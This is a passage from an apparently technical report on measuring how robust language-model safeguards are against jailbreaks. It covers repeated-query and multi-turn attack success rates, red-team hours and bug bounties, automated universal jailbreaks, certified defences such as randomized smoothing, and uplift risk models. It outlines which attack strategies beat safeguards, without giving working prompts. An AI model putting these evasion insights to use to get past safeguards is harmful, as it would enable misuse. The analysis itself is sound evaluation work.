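The same effect appears in filters. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) tested guardrails in which a language model decides whether to let a request through, and counted an attack as successful if the guardrail allowed at least one of N queries. For one guardrail, the share of successful attacks reached 80 percent by 40 queries. If all queries were independent and equally likely to get through, a 4 percent chance per query would produce that result. Another guardrail, which its developers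 had tuned to meet a limit of 10 percent, stayed at or below 7 percent through 100 queries. Its statistical guarantee does not cover repeated queries, so the 7 percent is only an experimental result.

The formula can overstate the danger when an operator monitors use. If the hypothetical assistant suspends an account after ten refused requests for dangerous recipes, an attacker with one account and a 1 percent chance of success per attempt has a 9.6 percent chance overall instead of 63 percent. Ten accounts allow 100 attempts, which brings the chance back to 63 percent. The attacker's effort then includes opening accounts, which a test on a copy of the model without account controls won't measure.

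### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Independent repetition assumes the attacker learns nothing between attempts. A static test makes a similar assumption, because it uses the same prepared attacks on every model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the attack for the particular defence.

Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI against single prompts and against attacks that could adapt over a conversation (Conley and Chang, 2026, *Proprietary Problems*). Depending on the model, single prompts succeeded 2.19 to 64.91 percent of the time, and conversations 7.89 to 88.30 percent. The models also ranked differently on the two tests, so the safest model on single prompts was not necessarily the safest in conversation. In an earlier report by the same two researchers, open-weight models (whose files anyone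 can download) were two to ten times as vulnerable in conversations as to single prompts, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

A determined attacker can do more than adapt over a conversation, such as spending weeks studying one model's safeguards before writing an attack. That attacker can still use the prepared attacks in a static test, so a properly graded static success rate is best read as a lower limit on what someone with the same access could achieve. Developers can also lower the static rate by training a model to refuse the attacks in the test, which may not protect it against new ones.

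Developers differ in how much of this they publish. VentureBeat compared what they disclose about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. Anthropic gave attack success rates for four settings in which its agents operate. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 (the document published with the model) included benchmark scores but did not break them down by setting or show how the rates change with repeated attempts. Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant than its predecessors without giving absolute rates. A relative improvement alone is hard to use in a safety case, since halving a success rate could mean going from 80 percent to 40 or from 2 percent to 1.

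### Expert time

AISI comes closer to measuring effort, as the Chalmers researchers wanted. Its red team looks for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable methods that make a model answer almost any request its safeguards should block. Davies contrasts these with getting a model to produce one toxic remark, because a harmful project needs accurate help over many exchanges.

AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. That is a 100 percent success rate for every system, but the rate doesn't show how much the effort required differed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that an expert needed about 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading model as in another released six months earlier. Davies reports that the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

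How much protection this adds depends on how long the attacker will keep trying. Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard rate is constant and these times are averages for expert attackers.

| Time the attacker spends | Chance of success, 10-minute model | Chance of success, 7-hour model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 63% | 2% |
| 1 hour | 99.8% | 13% |
| 7 hours | almost 100% | 63% |
| 40 hours | almost 100% | 99.7% |

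The stronger safeguards would stop most experts who give up after an hour, but almost none who keep trying for a working week. Less skilled attackers would need longer, but a single time for each model is not enough to tell how much longer, or how widely experts differ.

The improvement also does not carry over from one developer to another. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute's view that differences in robustness usually come from how much effort and money a company has put into its defences. Davies found only a weak correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks, with capability accounting for about 10 percent of the variation in resistance. A developer therefore needs its own measurement for each model and each kind of request. Risk modellers can then try to convert the measured times into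 expected harm.

### Searches that end without a success

Sometimes the testers stop before they find anything, and the developer reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak in N hours. Statisticians call such an observation censored, which means the time to success is unknown but longer than the time the tester spent. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends.

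Leaving out the unfinished searches makes a system look weaker than it is. Suppose 10 testers each have up to 40 hours to attack the hypothetical assistant. Three succeed, after 5, 12 and 30 hours, and the other seven use all their time without success. The average for the three successes is 16 hours. But the ten testers spent 327 hours altogether and succeeded three times, so if the hazard rate is constant, the estimated average time to a success is

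327 / 3 = 109 hours.

Testers who leave early need a different calculation. Suppose two of the seven gave up after 10 hours. Ten people were working when the first jailbreak was found at 5 hours, seven at 12 hours and six at 30 hours. The estimated probability that the assistant withstands one tester for 40 hours is therefore

9/10 × 6/7 × 5/6 = 64 percent.

This method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, needs no assumption about the hazard rate, but it assumes that the people who left were as likely to succeed later as those who stayed. The Chalmers experiment gives reason to doubt this, since some students contributed nothing for lack of ideas. If the weaker testers leave first, the estimate will exaggerate how easily a typical tester succeeds.

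Suppose 50 testers spend 20 hours each, 1,000 hours in total, and none of them succeeds. If the hazard rate λ is constant, the chance of this result is exp(−1,000λ), which falls to 5 percent when λ is about 0.003 per hour. The developer can then claim with 95 percent confidence that the hazard rate is no higher than that. At that limit, an attacker would still have a 6 percent chance of success in 20 hours, 45 percent in 200 hours, and 95 percent in 1,000 hours.

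Only the 6 percent figure holds without assuming a constant rate, because the developer can treat each tester as one 20-hour trial and apply the ordinary bound for 50 trials without a success. Nobody in the test worked for more than 20 hours, so the other two figures are extrapolations. The Chalmers phases suggest how those extrapolations could be wrong. If understanding the assistant's safeguards takes 30 hours, all 50 testers stopped while they were still learning, and the results contain no information about an attacker who goes further.

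A large total of red-teaming hours can therefore be less impressive than it sounds. According to VentureBeat, the original GPT-5 system card described more than 5,000 hours of red teaming by over 400 external testers. That is roughly 12 hours per person. Many people working briefly will probably try a wider range of ideas but get less deep into the system than a few people working for months, so a safety case should report how the hours were distributed among testers as well as the total.

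### Bug bounties

In a bug bounty, a developer pays outsiders who report flaws. This can attract people the developer would not have thought to hire, and it gives them a reason to adapt their attacks. But the developer mainly sees the reported flaws, so it has to guess how much effort went into failed attacks.

Suppose 500 people register for a bounty on the assistant and nobody reports a universal jailbreak. If each of them worked for 10 hours, the total is 5,000 hours and the bound on the hazard rate is 0.0006 per hour. At Chalmers, only 13 of the 22 people at the briefing sent in a report. If the same share of the 500 took part, about 295 people worked a total of 2,950 hours, and the bound rises to 0.001 per hour. Account logs can correct the estimate of hours spent using the assistant, but not the estimate of hours spent planning or practising on another model.

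An absence of reports can also mean that someone found a jailbreak and did not report it, perhaps because they expected a better price elsewhere or wanted to use it later. This person is indistinguishable in the records from one who tried and failed. Statistical methods for censored data usually assume that people's reasons for stopping are unrelated to success. Withheld jailbreaks violate that assumption and make the system look safer than it is.

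Prizes are hard to set. The six students who came to the final meeting at Chalmers had been the most active, and most of them said the prize had not affected what they did. Olovsson and colleagues worried that small prizes would not motivate anybody and that large ones would tempt people to cheat. They also suggested paying all participants according to their successes, because people may give up once they think somebody else will win.

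### From testers to real attackers

The result "no universal jailbreak found in 1,000 hours" describes what the testers achieved. To turn it into a conditional claim about attackers, the developer must assume that attackers are no more skilled than the testers, have no better tools, and face the same system. But an attacker may use an older version, a different language, or a product in which the filter works less well. Differences can also favour the developer, for instance when testers are allowed to keep going but real attackers lose their accounts.

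Testers and attackers may define success differently. A bounty might require answers to ten dangerous questions at a specified level of detail, while an attacker who already knows most of the subject needs only one. A test's standard can also be too low, as when a grader accepts an answer that sounds expert but would not work.

A test may not reproduce the way attackers build on each other's work. The Chalmers rules forbade the students to cooperate, although most of those consulted afterwards said they would have preferred small groups and that these would be closer to real life. Attackers on the internet can share partial results, so 100 of them spending 10 hours each may get further than 100 testers working alone for the same time.

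With these assumptions, a red team can support a claim such as "an attacker with this access, skill and time has at most a 6 percent chance of success". An estimate of how often attackers try has to come from another source.

### Why such claims expire

A red-team result can become outdated while the model stays exactly the same, because the attackers get better methods.

In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation weakens both parts of an argument a developer might have made before, that a jailbreak took many hours of scarce expert labour and that few people with the necessary skill would want to do harm. A program can run continuously, and its user may need much less skill than its inventor.

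Suppose the 1,000 hours of testing on the assistant cost £100 an hour, or £100,000 altogether. If a program can later do work of the same quality for £1 an hour, an attacker can buy the equivalent of the whole test for £1,000. The bound is still 0.003 per expert hour, but the chance of success for an attacker with £1,000 could now be as high as 95 percent, up from 3 percent. A gradual fall in price has the same effect more slowly. If the price halves every six months, work that cost £100,000 at the time of the test will cost £6,250 two years later.

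This can happen even if the program is worse than a human expert. If it is a tenth as effective per hour and costs a hundredth as much per hour, it still gives the attacker ten times as much effective effort for the same money. If it also finds a kind of attack that no tester had tried, the old hazard rate is wrong too, and recalculating the cost is not enough to support the claim.

Developers can respond by improving the safeguards, as the 40-fold rise in expert time shows. They can also use the automated attacks in their own tests, which makes it cheaper to repeat a test whenever something changes. If they do, they have to report the computing budget as part of the effort, because an automated red team that fails with £100 of computing may succeed with £10,000. AISI showed in a 2026 post on agent evaluations that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable AI agents appear.

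A claim based on red teaming should therefore state the test date, the testers' methods, and the events that would invalidate it. For the assistant, these events could include any update to the model or filter, the publication of a new kind of attack, and a fall in the cost of automated attacks below a stated level. A fixed expiry date is also useful, because the developer may not hear about a new attack method until somebody has used it.

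## Proofs of robustness and estimates of rare failures

A red-team result may no longer hold once attackers find a better method. A mathematical proof stays valid longer because it covers every input in a defined set A, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. If a developer proves that no input in A makes the system fail, the expected number of breaches by attackers limited to A is zero, so the developer does not need to estimate how often they will attack.

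Proofs of robustness are hard to obtain for large neural networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that exact methods, which either find a failing input or prove that none exists, had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations (the values a network computes internally). Conservative methods scale further, but they may fail to certify a network that is safe.

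### Randomised smoothing

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy that looks identical to a person, because an attacker has slightly changed the pixels. Randomised smoothing limits such attacks without analysing the inside of the network:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel of each copy.
2. Run the ordinary classifier on all the copies.
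3. Return the label that it gives most often.
4. Calculate how far an attacker could change the original image without changing that answer.

Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the answer stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01, then

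R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16.

A change of size 1.0 could turn one pixel from black to white, or shift 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255.

The proof works because the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, so the noisy copies of the original image and of the altered one overlap heavily. Out of all classifiers with the observed pA, Cohen and colleagues find the one whose probability for the original label would fall most after a change of size d. With two labels, that probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). In the example, a change of size 1.0 lowers it from 99 to 63 percent, which is still a majority, and a change of size 1.16 lowers it to 50 percent. They also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from pA and pB alone.

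They tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least the given radius.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. The percentages are also averages over test images, and an attacker who can choose the image may start from one of the 51 percent with no certificate at radius 0.5.

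### Probability inside the certificate

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate a lower limit for it, normally from 100,000 noisy copies. They accept a 0.1 percent chance that the resulting certificate is wrong. If all n copies get the same label, the lower limit is 0.001^(1/n), which is the bound for failure-free tests in another form. It takes 688 unanimous copies to establish that pA is at least 0.99 and certify the radius of 1.16. Even 100,000 unanimous copies increase the radius to only about 1.9.

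This probability is easier to defend than an attack rate because the defender's computer draws the noise and the attacker cannot choose it. Once in use, however, the classifier saves time by answering from far fewer copies, for example 100, and either abstains or accepts a small chance of returning the wrong label. If that chance can be as high as 0.1 percent per answer, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts may have up to a 63 percent chance of getting at least one wrong label, even inside the certified radius. The developer can set a stricter limit, but the classifier then needs more copies or abstains more often. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can also design changes that make the classifier abstain often. A filter that blocks a request whenever it abstains would remain safe, but an attacker could easily disrupt it.

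### From pixels to text

Proofs for language models usually limit how many tokens (words or parts of words) or characters the attacker may change, because a word can't be changed by 1 percent the way a pixel can. The number of changes is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. A paraphrase can replace nearly every word of a request without changing its meaning, and adding just the word "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence.

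Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword each of 309 harmful questions in 25 ways, without trying to evade safeguards. One question asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The model Qwen2.5-7B had an estimated 1 in 5,000 chance of answering it harmfully, but a 45 percent chance for the most dangerous rewording. That rewording shared only a few words with the original, so a certificate that covered a handful of changed tokens would not have covered it.

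The set of inputs a proof must cover is harder to define for agents, because they also read web pages, files and the output of other programs. An attacker who controls a web page can fill it with thousands of tokens, and a proof that covers only changes to a few words of the user's message does not apply to that attack.

SmoothLLM, an early attempt to certify language models against jailbreaks, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the responses. If each of N copies independently has probability a of not producing a jailbreak, the defence holds with probability

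Σ C(N, t) a^t (1 − a)^(N−t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N.

With ten copies and a = 0.8, this is 99.4 percent. But a depends on the attack. The formal certificate in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) assumes that the attacker's added text stops working once at least k of its characters have changed, so it doesn't cover text that still works after that many changes.

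*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds, since attack success falls exponentially as more characters change and does not drop suddenly to zero. It therefore allows an attack to survive the changes with probability up to ε, and bases its bounds on two known kinds of attack. These bounds are more believable for those attacks, but they lack the main advantage of a proof, because a new attack may behave differently. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) extends the theoretical analysis to smoothing defences in general, including those for closed models.

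Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, limit the number of changed tokens and make no assumption about how fragile the attack is. Their system repeatedly hides all but k of the N tokens in the user's text, has a model judge each selection safe or harmful, and takes the majority verdict. If the attacker changes R tokens, the probability that a random selection contains none of them is

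P = C(N − R, k) / C(N, k).

They certify R changes whenever pA − pB > 1 − 2P. This condition appears to be too weak. Suppose a request has 100 tokens, each selection keeps 10, and 99 percent of selections give the verdict "harmful". The condition then certifies up to 35 changed tokens. But with 35 changes, about 99 percent of the selections contain at least one changed token, and nothing in the proof prevents all of those verdicts from flipping. Since a share of up to 1 − P can move from one verdict to the other, the gap has to satisfy

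pA − pB > 2(1 − P),

which certifies only 6 changes. Seven would put a changed token in more than half of the selections, so no certificate of this kind could cover them even if every verdict had been the same.

Cheng and colleagues also report that their method cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama-3 from 84.2 to 1.2 percent. This is an experimental result about particular attacks, and neither it nor the proof depends on the other. They describe the certificate as deterministic, but they estimate pA from random selections, typically with a 0.1 percent chance of error, as in the image case.

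The method would also require a lot of computation for the hypothetical assistant. If the filter judged 100 altered copies of each of the 10 million daily requests, it would have to run a billion times a day. A developer could use the method only for a small part of the system with a narrow input format, where a limit on changes is easier to justify.

### The share of nearby inputs that fail

When a proof is impossible, because some input in the set does cause a failure or because the network is too large, a developer can estimate what fraction of the set causes failures. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) estimate the probability that an input near a given one causes a failure. This requires a probability distribution over the nearby inputs, which could, for example, treat all small changes to an image as equally likely.

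Random sampling would rarely find a failure, so multi-level splitting approaches failure in stages. It measures how close each input comes to failing, for example by the gap between the model's scores for the right label and the closest wrong one. It draws 10,000 random inputs, keeps the 1,000 that come closest, and sets a threshold at the least close of these. It then copies them until there are 10,000 again and moves each copy at random without letting it fall back below the threshold. A random input is about one-tenth as likely to reach each new threshold as the one before, so if failures appear after nine stages, the estimated probability of failure is about 1 in a billion.

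Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that, of 500 claims about the network, 172 were false and 328 were true. Splitting found a counterexample to every false claim and estimated a failure rate of zero for every true one. Random sampling with ten billion samples found no counterexample to 8 of the false claims. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for random sampling. Splitting also worked on an image network with about 2 million parameters, where its estimates agreed with random sampling when failures were common enough for random sampling to measure.

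The estimate can show changes in robustness that a yes-or-no certificate would miss. When Webb and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits to resist pixel changes of up to 0.1, its robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to fall after about 20 rounds of training.

An estimate of zero is weaker than a proof, because the method stops once the probability falls below a cutoff the tester chose. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be unsuitable against an effective adversary, and recommend it for cases where failing inputs arise by chance.

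### Rare outputs of language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for estimating how often a random input makes a language model choose a particular token. Wu and Hilton used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of artificial input, such as random Python code. They used more than 4 billion random inputs to closely approximate the true probabilities for comparison. They picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

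Two of the methods search for inputs that favour the target token, using importance sampling as some tests of self-driving cars do. The other two extrapolate from the model's activations. The better of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each recorded activation into two parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines them across samples, so that n real samples produce n² artificial ones. It can detect a rare output without finding any input that causes it.

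Importance sampling did best in their tests, followed by Quadratic Logit Decomposition. The simplest extrapolation method was hardly better than guessing a constant. Their scoring rule punishes underestimates more than overestimates: for a true probability p and an estimate q, the penalty is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero would receive an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a formula they fitted to the true probabilities.

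In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that a developer would not have those true probabilities. They repeated the comparison with a scoring rule that allows estimates of zero. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest outputs because it found no input that produced them. Quadratic Logit Decomposition tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest outputs. Their own method, which applies multi-level splitting to activations, was less biased but varied more from one token to another. When the scoring rule penalized overestimates and underestimates equally, their method did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition on two of the three models and about equally well on the third. Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better when the rule penalized underestimates much more heavily.

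Underestimating the failure rate is usually worse for a safety case than overestimating it, so a developer might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate. An estimate of zero from importance sampling should be taken to mean only that the search found no failures. All these results are for single-token outputs from tiny models, while a harmful recipe is hundreds of tokens long.

Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that a model's complete answer to a given question is harmful, using five open models with safety training. Repeated attempts again uncovered many more failures. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful questions when judged on its single most likely answer, and to 74 percent at least once in 10,000 random answers.

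To avoid sampling 10,000 answers, they alter the model's activations to create a less safe version and apply importance sampling to its answers. The results generally matched brute-force estimates while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. Some of their estimates are much smaller, down to 5 in a trillion, and 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to confirm those. The method needs access to the model's weights, and any mistakes by the model that judges the answers affect the estimates.

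### Forecasts from small samples

A developer with 1,000 test queries may want to know about the worst of 100,000. Jones and colleagues forecast this with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers might use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. They take the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it to a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

For many distributions, the highest scores rise roughly linearly with ln n, where n is the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

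Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. A straight-line extrapolation shrinks the exponent by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, so the forecast is about 10⁻²·⁷, or 1 in 460, for the worst query in 10,000 and about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1 in 60, for the worst in 100,000. An attacker who found that last query and repeated it would succeed after about 60 tries on average.

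The forecast is sensitive to the few points that determine the line. If the worst query in 1,000 had a probability of 10⁻⁴·⁵, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 1 in 60 to 1 in 340.

Jones and colleagues tested their method on Claude models, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. They were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution. Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of ten. But the average error over the main set of forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that set is the same one in which 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the other 28 percent must have missed by a factor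 of more than 3,000 on average.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku instead sampled answers and counted those containing a telltale keyword. In that test, the method was right 75 percent of the time about whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

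Angell and colleagues later combined their own estimates with the same kind of forecast. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

They estimated F from 30 percent of their 7,725 reworded questions and accurately predicted the results on the rest. This is a mild test because they split the rewordings at random, so almost every question in the second group had other versions in the first. The second group was also only about twice as large as the first.

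A forecast for the hypothetical assistant would have to extrapolate by a factor of 10,000, from 1,000 test queries to 10 million daily requests. The worst-query forecasts of Jones and colleagues covered at most a factor of 900. They expect the method to extend further but have not shown that it does. The method also assumes that the mix of queries stays the same, so a developer could use it only to claim that more traffic of the same kind is unlikely to produce a query above a stated risk. The forecast would no longer support that claim once attackers changed their approach.

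### Rare failures that are hard or easy to find

How rare a failure is doesn't determine how hard it is to find. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code 256 bits long. It is easy to estimate the probability of a particular code by treating the output as random, even though finding an input that produces it is infeasible. Most flaws in an assistant are unlikely to be this hard to find.

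Suppose one ordinary request in a billion makes the assistant write a dangerous recipe. At 10 million requests a day, that averages one accidental recipe every 100 days. How quickly an attacker could get the recipe depends on which requests fail, even when the estimated fraction is the same. If the failing requests all contain a nine-digit code that someone planted during training, that person needs only one request, while an outsider with no hints has to guess the code. If the failing requests are those in a language that few customers use, an attacker may try that language within hours.

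Such an estimate can therefore support a claim about accidents, as long as the distribution used for it matches ordinary use. To support a claim about attackers, the developer must add evidence about the search for failures, such as how long skilled testers took to find one and what hints the system gave them. Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling already contains such a search. Any red-teaming method can become an estimator if testers can calculate how much more often it produces each input than ordinary use does. A developer who runs one should report both the estimated probability of the failure and the effort the search took to find it.

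## Risk models built on expert estimates

To estimate harm from red-team results, a developer also needs to know how many people will attempt an attack, how long they will persist, and how much damage a successful attack would do. Risk modellers ask experts to estimate these figures and combine the estimates with the test results.

### From evasion time to expected harm

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) set out such a calculation, which they call an uplift model. Uplift is the risk that an AI system adds. Their hypothetical developer is concerned about novices who try to use an AI assistant to cause large-scale harm. A novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and an attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks.

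| Input | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts a year | Expert judgement |
| D | Expected damage from one successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| f(t) | How attempts are distributed over the time t that people invest | Expert judgement |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no assistant | Expert judgement |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with an unguarded assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
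| Q | Requests a novice makes per month to an unguarded assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Time needed to get r requests past the safeguards | Red-team tests |

Safeguards enter the model only as a delay. A novice who needs r answers works for r/Q months with an unguarded assistant, and for r/Q + E(r) months with a guarded one. At the end of either period the novice has the same answers, so the chance of success is the same:

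p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Suppose a novice makes 30 requests a month, or 90 in 3 months, to an assistant without safeguards. If getting 90 requests past safeguards takes 9 extra months, the novice needs 12 months to reach the chance of success they would otherwise have had after 3.

The yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where p is the curve for the situation in question. The uplift of the guarded assistant is R_post − R_none.

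Clymer and colleagues' formula for R_none contains p_pre instead of the p_none their definitions require, apparently a misprint. A developer who used the formula as printed would subtract the risk of an unguarded assistant, so any safeguard that worked at all would give a negative uplift.

### Ten attempts a year

Suppose novices make 10 attempts a year with the hypothetical assistant. Half of the attempts last 3 months and half last 12 months. The safeguards add 9 months to the first 3 months of work, as above.

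| | Chance of success after 3 months | Chance of success after 12 months | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0 | 0.005 | 0.025D |
| Unguarded assistant | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25D |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05D |

The last figure is 10 × (½ × 0 + ½ × 0.01) × D. The uplift is 0.225D without safeguards and 0.025D with them. The misprinted formula would give an uplift of −0.2D with safeguards, which would imply that releasing the assistant prevents attacks.

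In this example, safeguards cut the total risk to a fifth for any number of attempts, so a developer could report that ratio without knowing a. But the ratio does not show whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because the yearly risk with safeguards is 0.005D for 1 attempt and 0.5D for 100.

Even the ratio depends on a guess about how patient attackers are. The safeguards cut the risk to 8 percent of what it would be without them if 10 percent of attempts continue for 12 months, but only to 24 percent if 90 percent do.

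Variation in evasion time between people also matters. Clymer and colleagues make E(r) a random variable, so a developer has to average the risk over its possible values rather than calculate the risk from the average delay. Suppose half of the novices get past the safeguards at once and the other half would need 18 months for the same 90 requests. The average delay is still 9 months, but the first half do as well as they would with an unguarded assistant. If the second half never succeed within a year, the yearly risk is 0.125D, two and a half times the earlier figure.

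### Assumptions about the attackers

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. Two of these are that a fixed number of attempts occur each year, spread evenly over time, and that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. Under these two assumptions, the assistant cannot attract people who would otherwise never have tried. If the guarded assistant drew in 10 more novices with the same patience, the yearly risk would double to 0.1D, and measuring evasion time would not detect the increase.

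The model also excludes anyone who succeeds in less than two weeks. It assumes that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would with an unguarded assistant, and that they gain nothing from exceeding a fixed number of requests a day. The assumption about order might overstate the risk if a blocked novice would waste time on a dead end, or understate it if the novice could get the blocked information from a textbook and use the assistant for everything else.

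In the finished safety case, "expert assessment" is the only evidence given that these assumptions are conservative and that the experts estimated the parameters conservatively. A reviewer who doubts the experts can check the red-team results but little else.

### One jailbreak for every attacker

The remaining assumption, that attempts are independent, is the most doubtful. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can publish it, which would reduce every novice's evasion time at once. In the example with 10 attempts, a jailbreak that worked all year would raise the yearly risk from 0.05D to 0.25D.

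Expected harm can be added up across attempts even if the attempts are related, because expected values add either way. The estimate goes wrong when the developer bases each novice's evasion time on testers who worked alone. A novice can also use a jailbreak found by a hobbyist who means no harm, so the chance of success depends on how many people are searching for jailbreaks.

Suppose 10,000 hobbyists look for jailbreaks, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding and publishing a universal one this year. The chance that at least one does so is 63 percent. If the jailbreak appears at the start of the year and nobody repairs the safeguards, the expected yearly risk is

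0.37 × 0.05D + 0.63 × 0.25D = 0.18D,

more than three times the estimate that ignores sharing.

Shared jailbreaks also make several successes in the same year more likely. With working safeguards, the chance of two or more successes among the 10 attempts is about 0.1 percent. With a public jailbreak, it rises to about 2.4 percent, although the expected number of successes rises only fivefold. Using a constant D for each success ignores the possibility that a society that could cope with one such disaster may not cope with two.

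Clymer and colleagues model the sharing of jailbreaks in a separate simulation. Novices begin attempts at random times. On a chosen date a universal jailbreak appears, and from then on every attempt proceeds as if the assistant had no safeguards. Novices keep their earlier progress. In the example above, a novice who has worked against the safeguards for 12 months has made as much progress as someone who has used an unguarded assistant for 3 months. If the jailbreak appeared at that point, the novice would have a 0.04 chance of success after 9 more months.

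Because attempts take months, the risk rises gradually after the jailbreak appears. In the run that Clymer and colleagues present, the risk crosses the developer's threshold three months after the jailbreak. Their hypothetical developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary but conclude that it is short enough in this simulation.

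The two-month margin has to cover the time the developer takes to discover a jailbreak, because the promised month starts only when the developer identifies the problem. If criminals share a jailbreak privately for more than two months before the developer hears of it, the risk may cross the threshold before the repair is due. The developer in the example tries to prevent this by paying for reported jailbreaks, buying them on black markets and having its red team search the internet as novices would.

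The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not change how often people make attempts. A well-publicised jailbreak might lead to more attempts, and doubling the attempts would double the risk. The three months apply only to slow threats. Clymer and colleagues say that a month is too long if a jailbreak would let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats to future work.

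They describe the uplift model as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but believe an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They also warn against making every assumption as pessimistic as possible, because repeated false alarms would burden the developer unnecessarily.

### Asking experts about one step of an attack

Clymer and colleagues do not test whether experts can supply the numbers their model needs. Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, have tried this for cyberattacks, which Barrett and colleagues consider a relatively well-understood kind of misuse.

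*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study that asked experts about a criminal group that breaks into a large American company. The experts considered only one step, developing and deploying malware. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated that the group would have a 25 percent chance of success at this step without a language model.

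The experts estimated how a language model would change that figure. The researchers described the model's skill using Cybench, a collection of 40 hacking exercises with the fastest human team's time for each. They picked five exercises with times between 7 minutes and 5½ hours. For each one, the experts assumed it was the hardest the model could solve, wrote down an estimate, discussed it with their group for five minutes, and revised it.

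Seven of the 20 people invited completed the workshop, and the researchers excluded two of them for misunderstanding the question. The resulting estimates were 30 to 35 percent for the models of the time and 40 to 65 percent for a model that could solve the hardest exercises.

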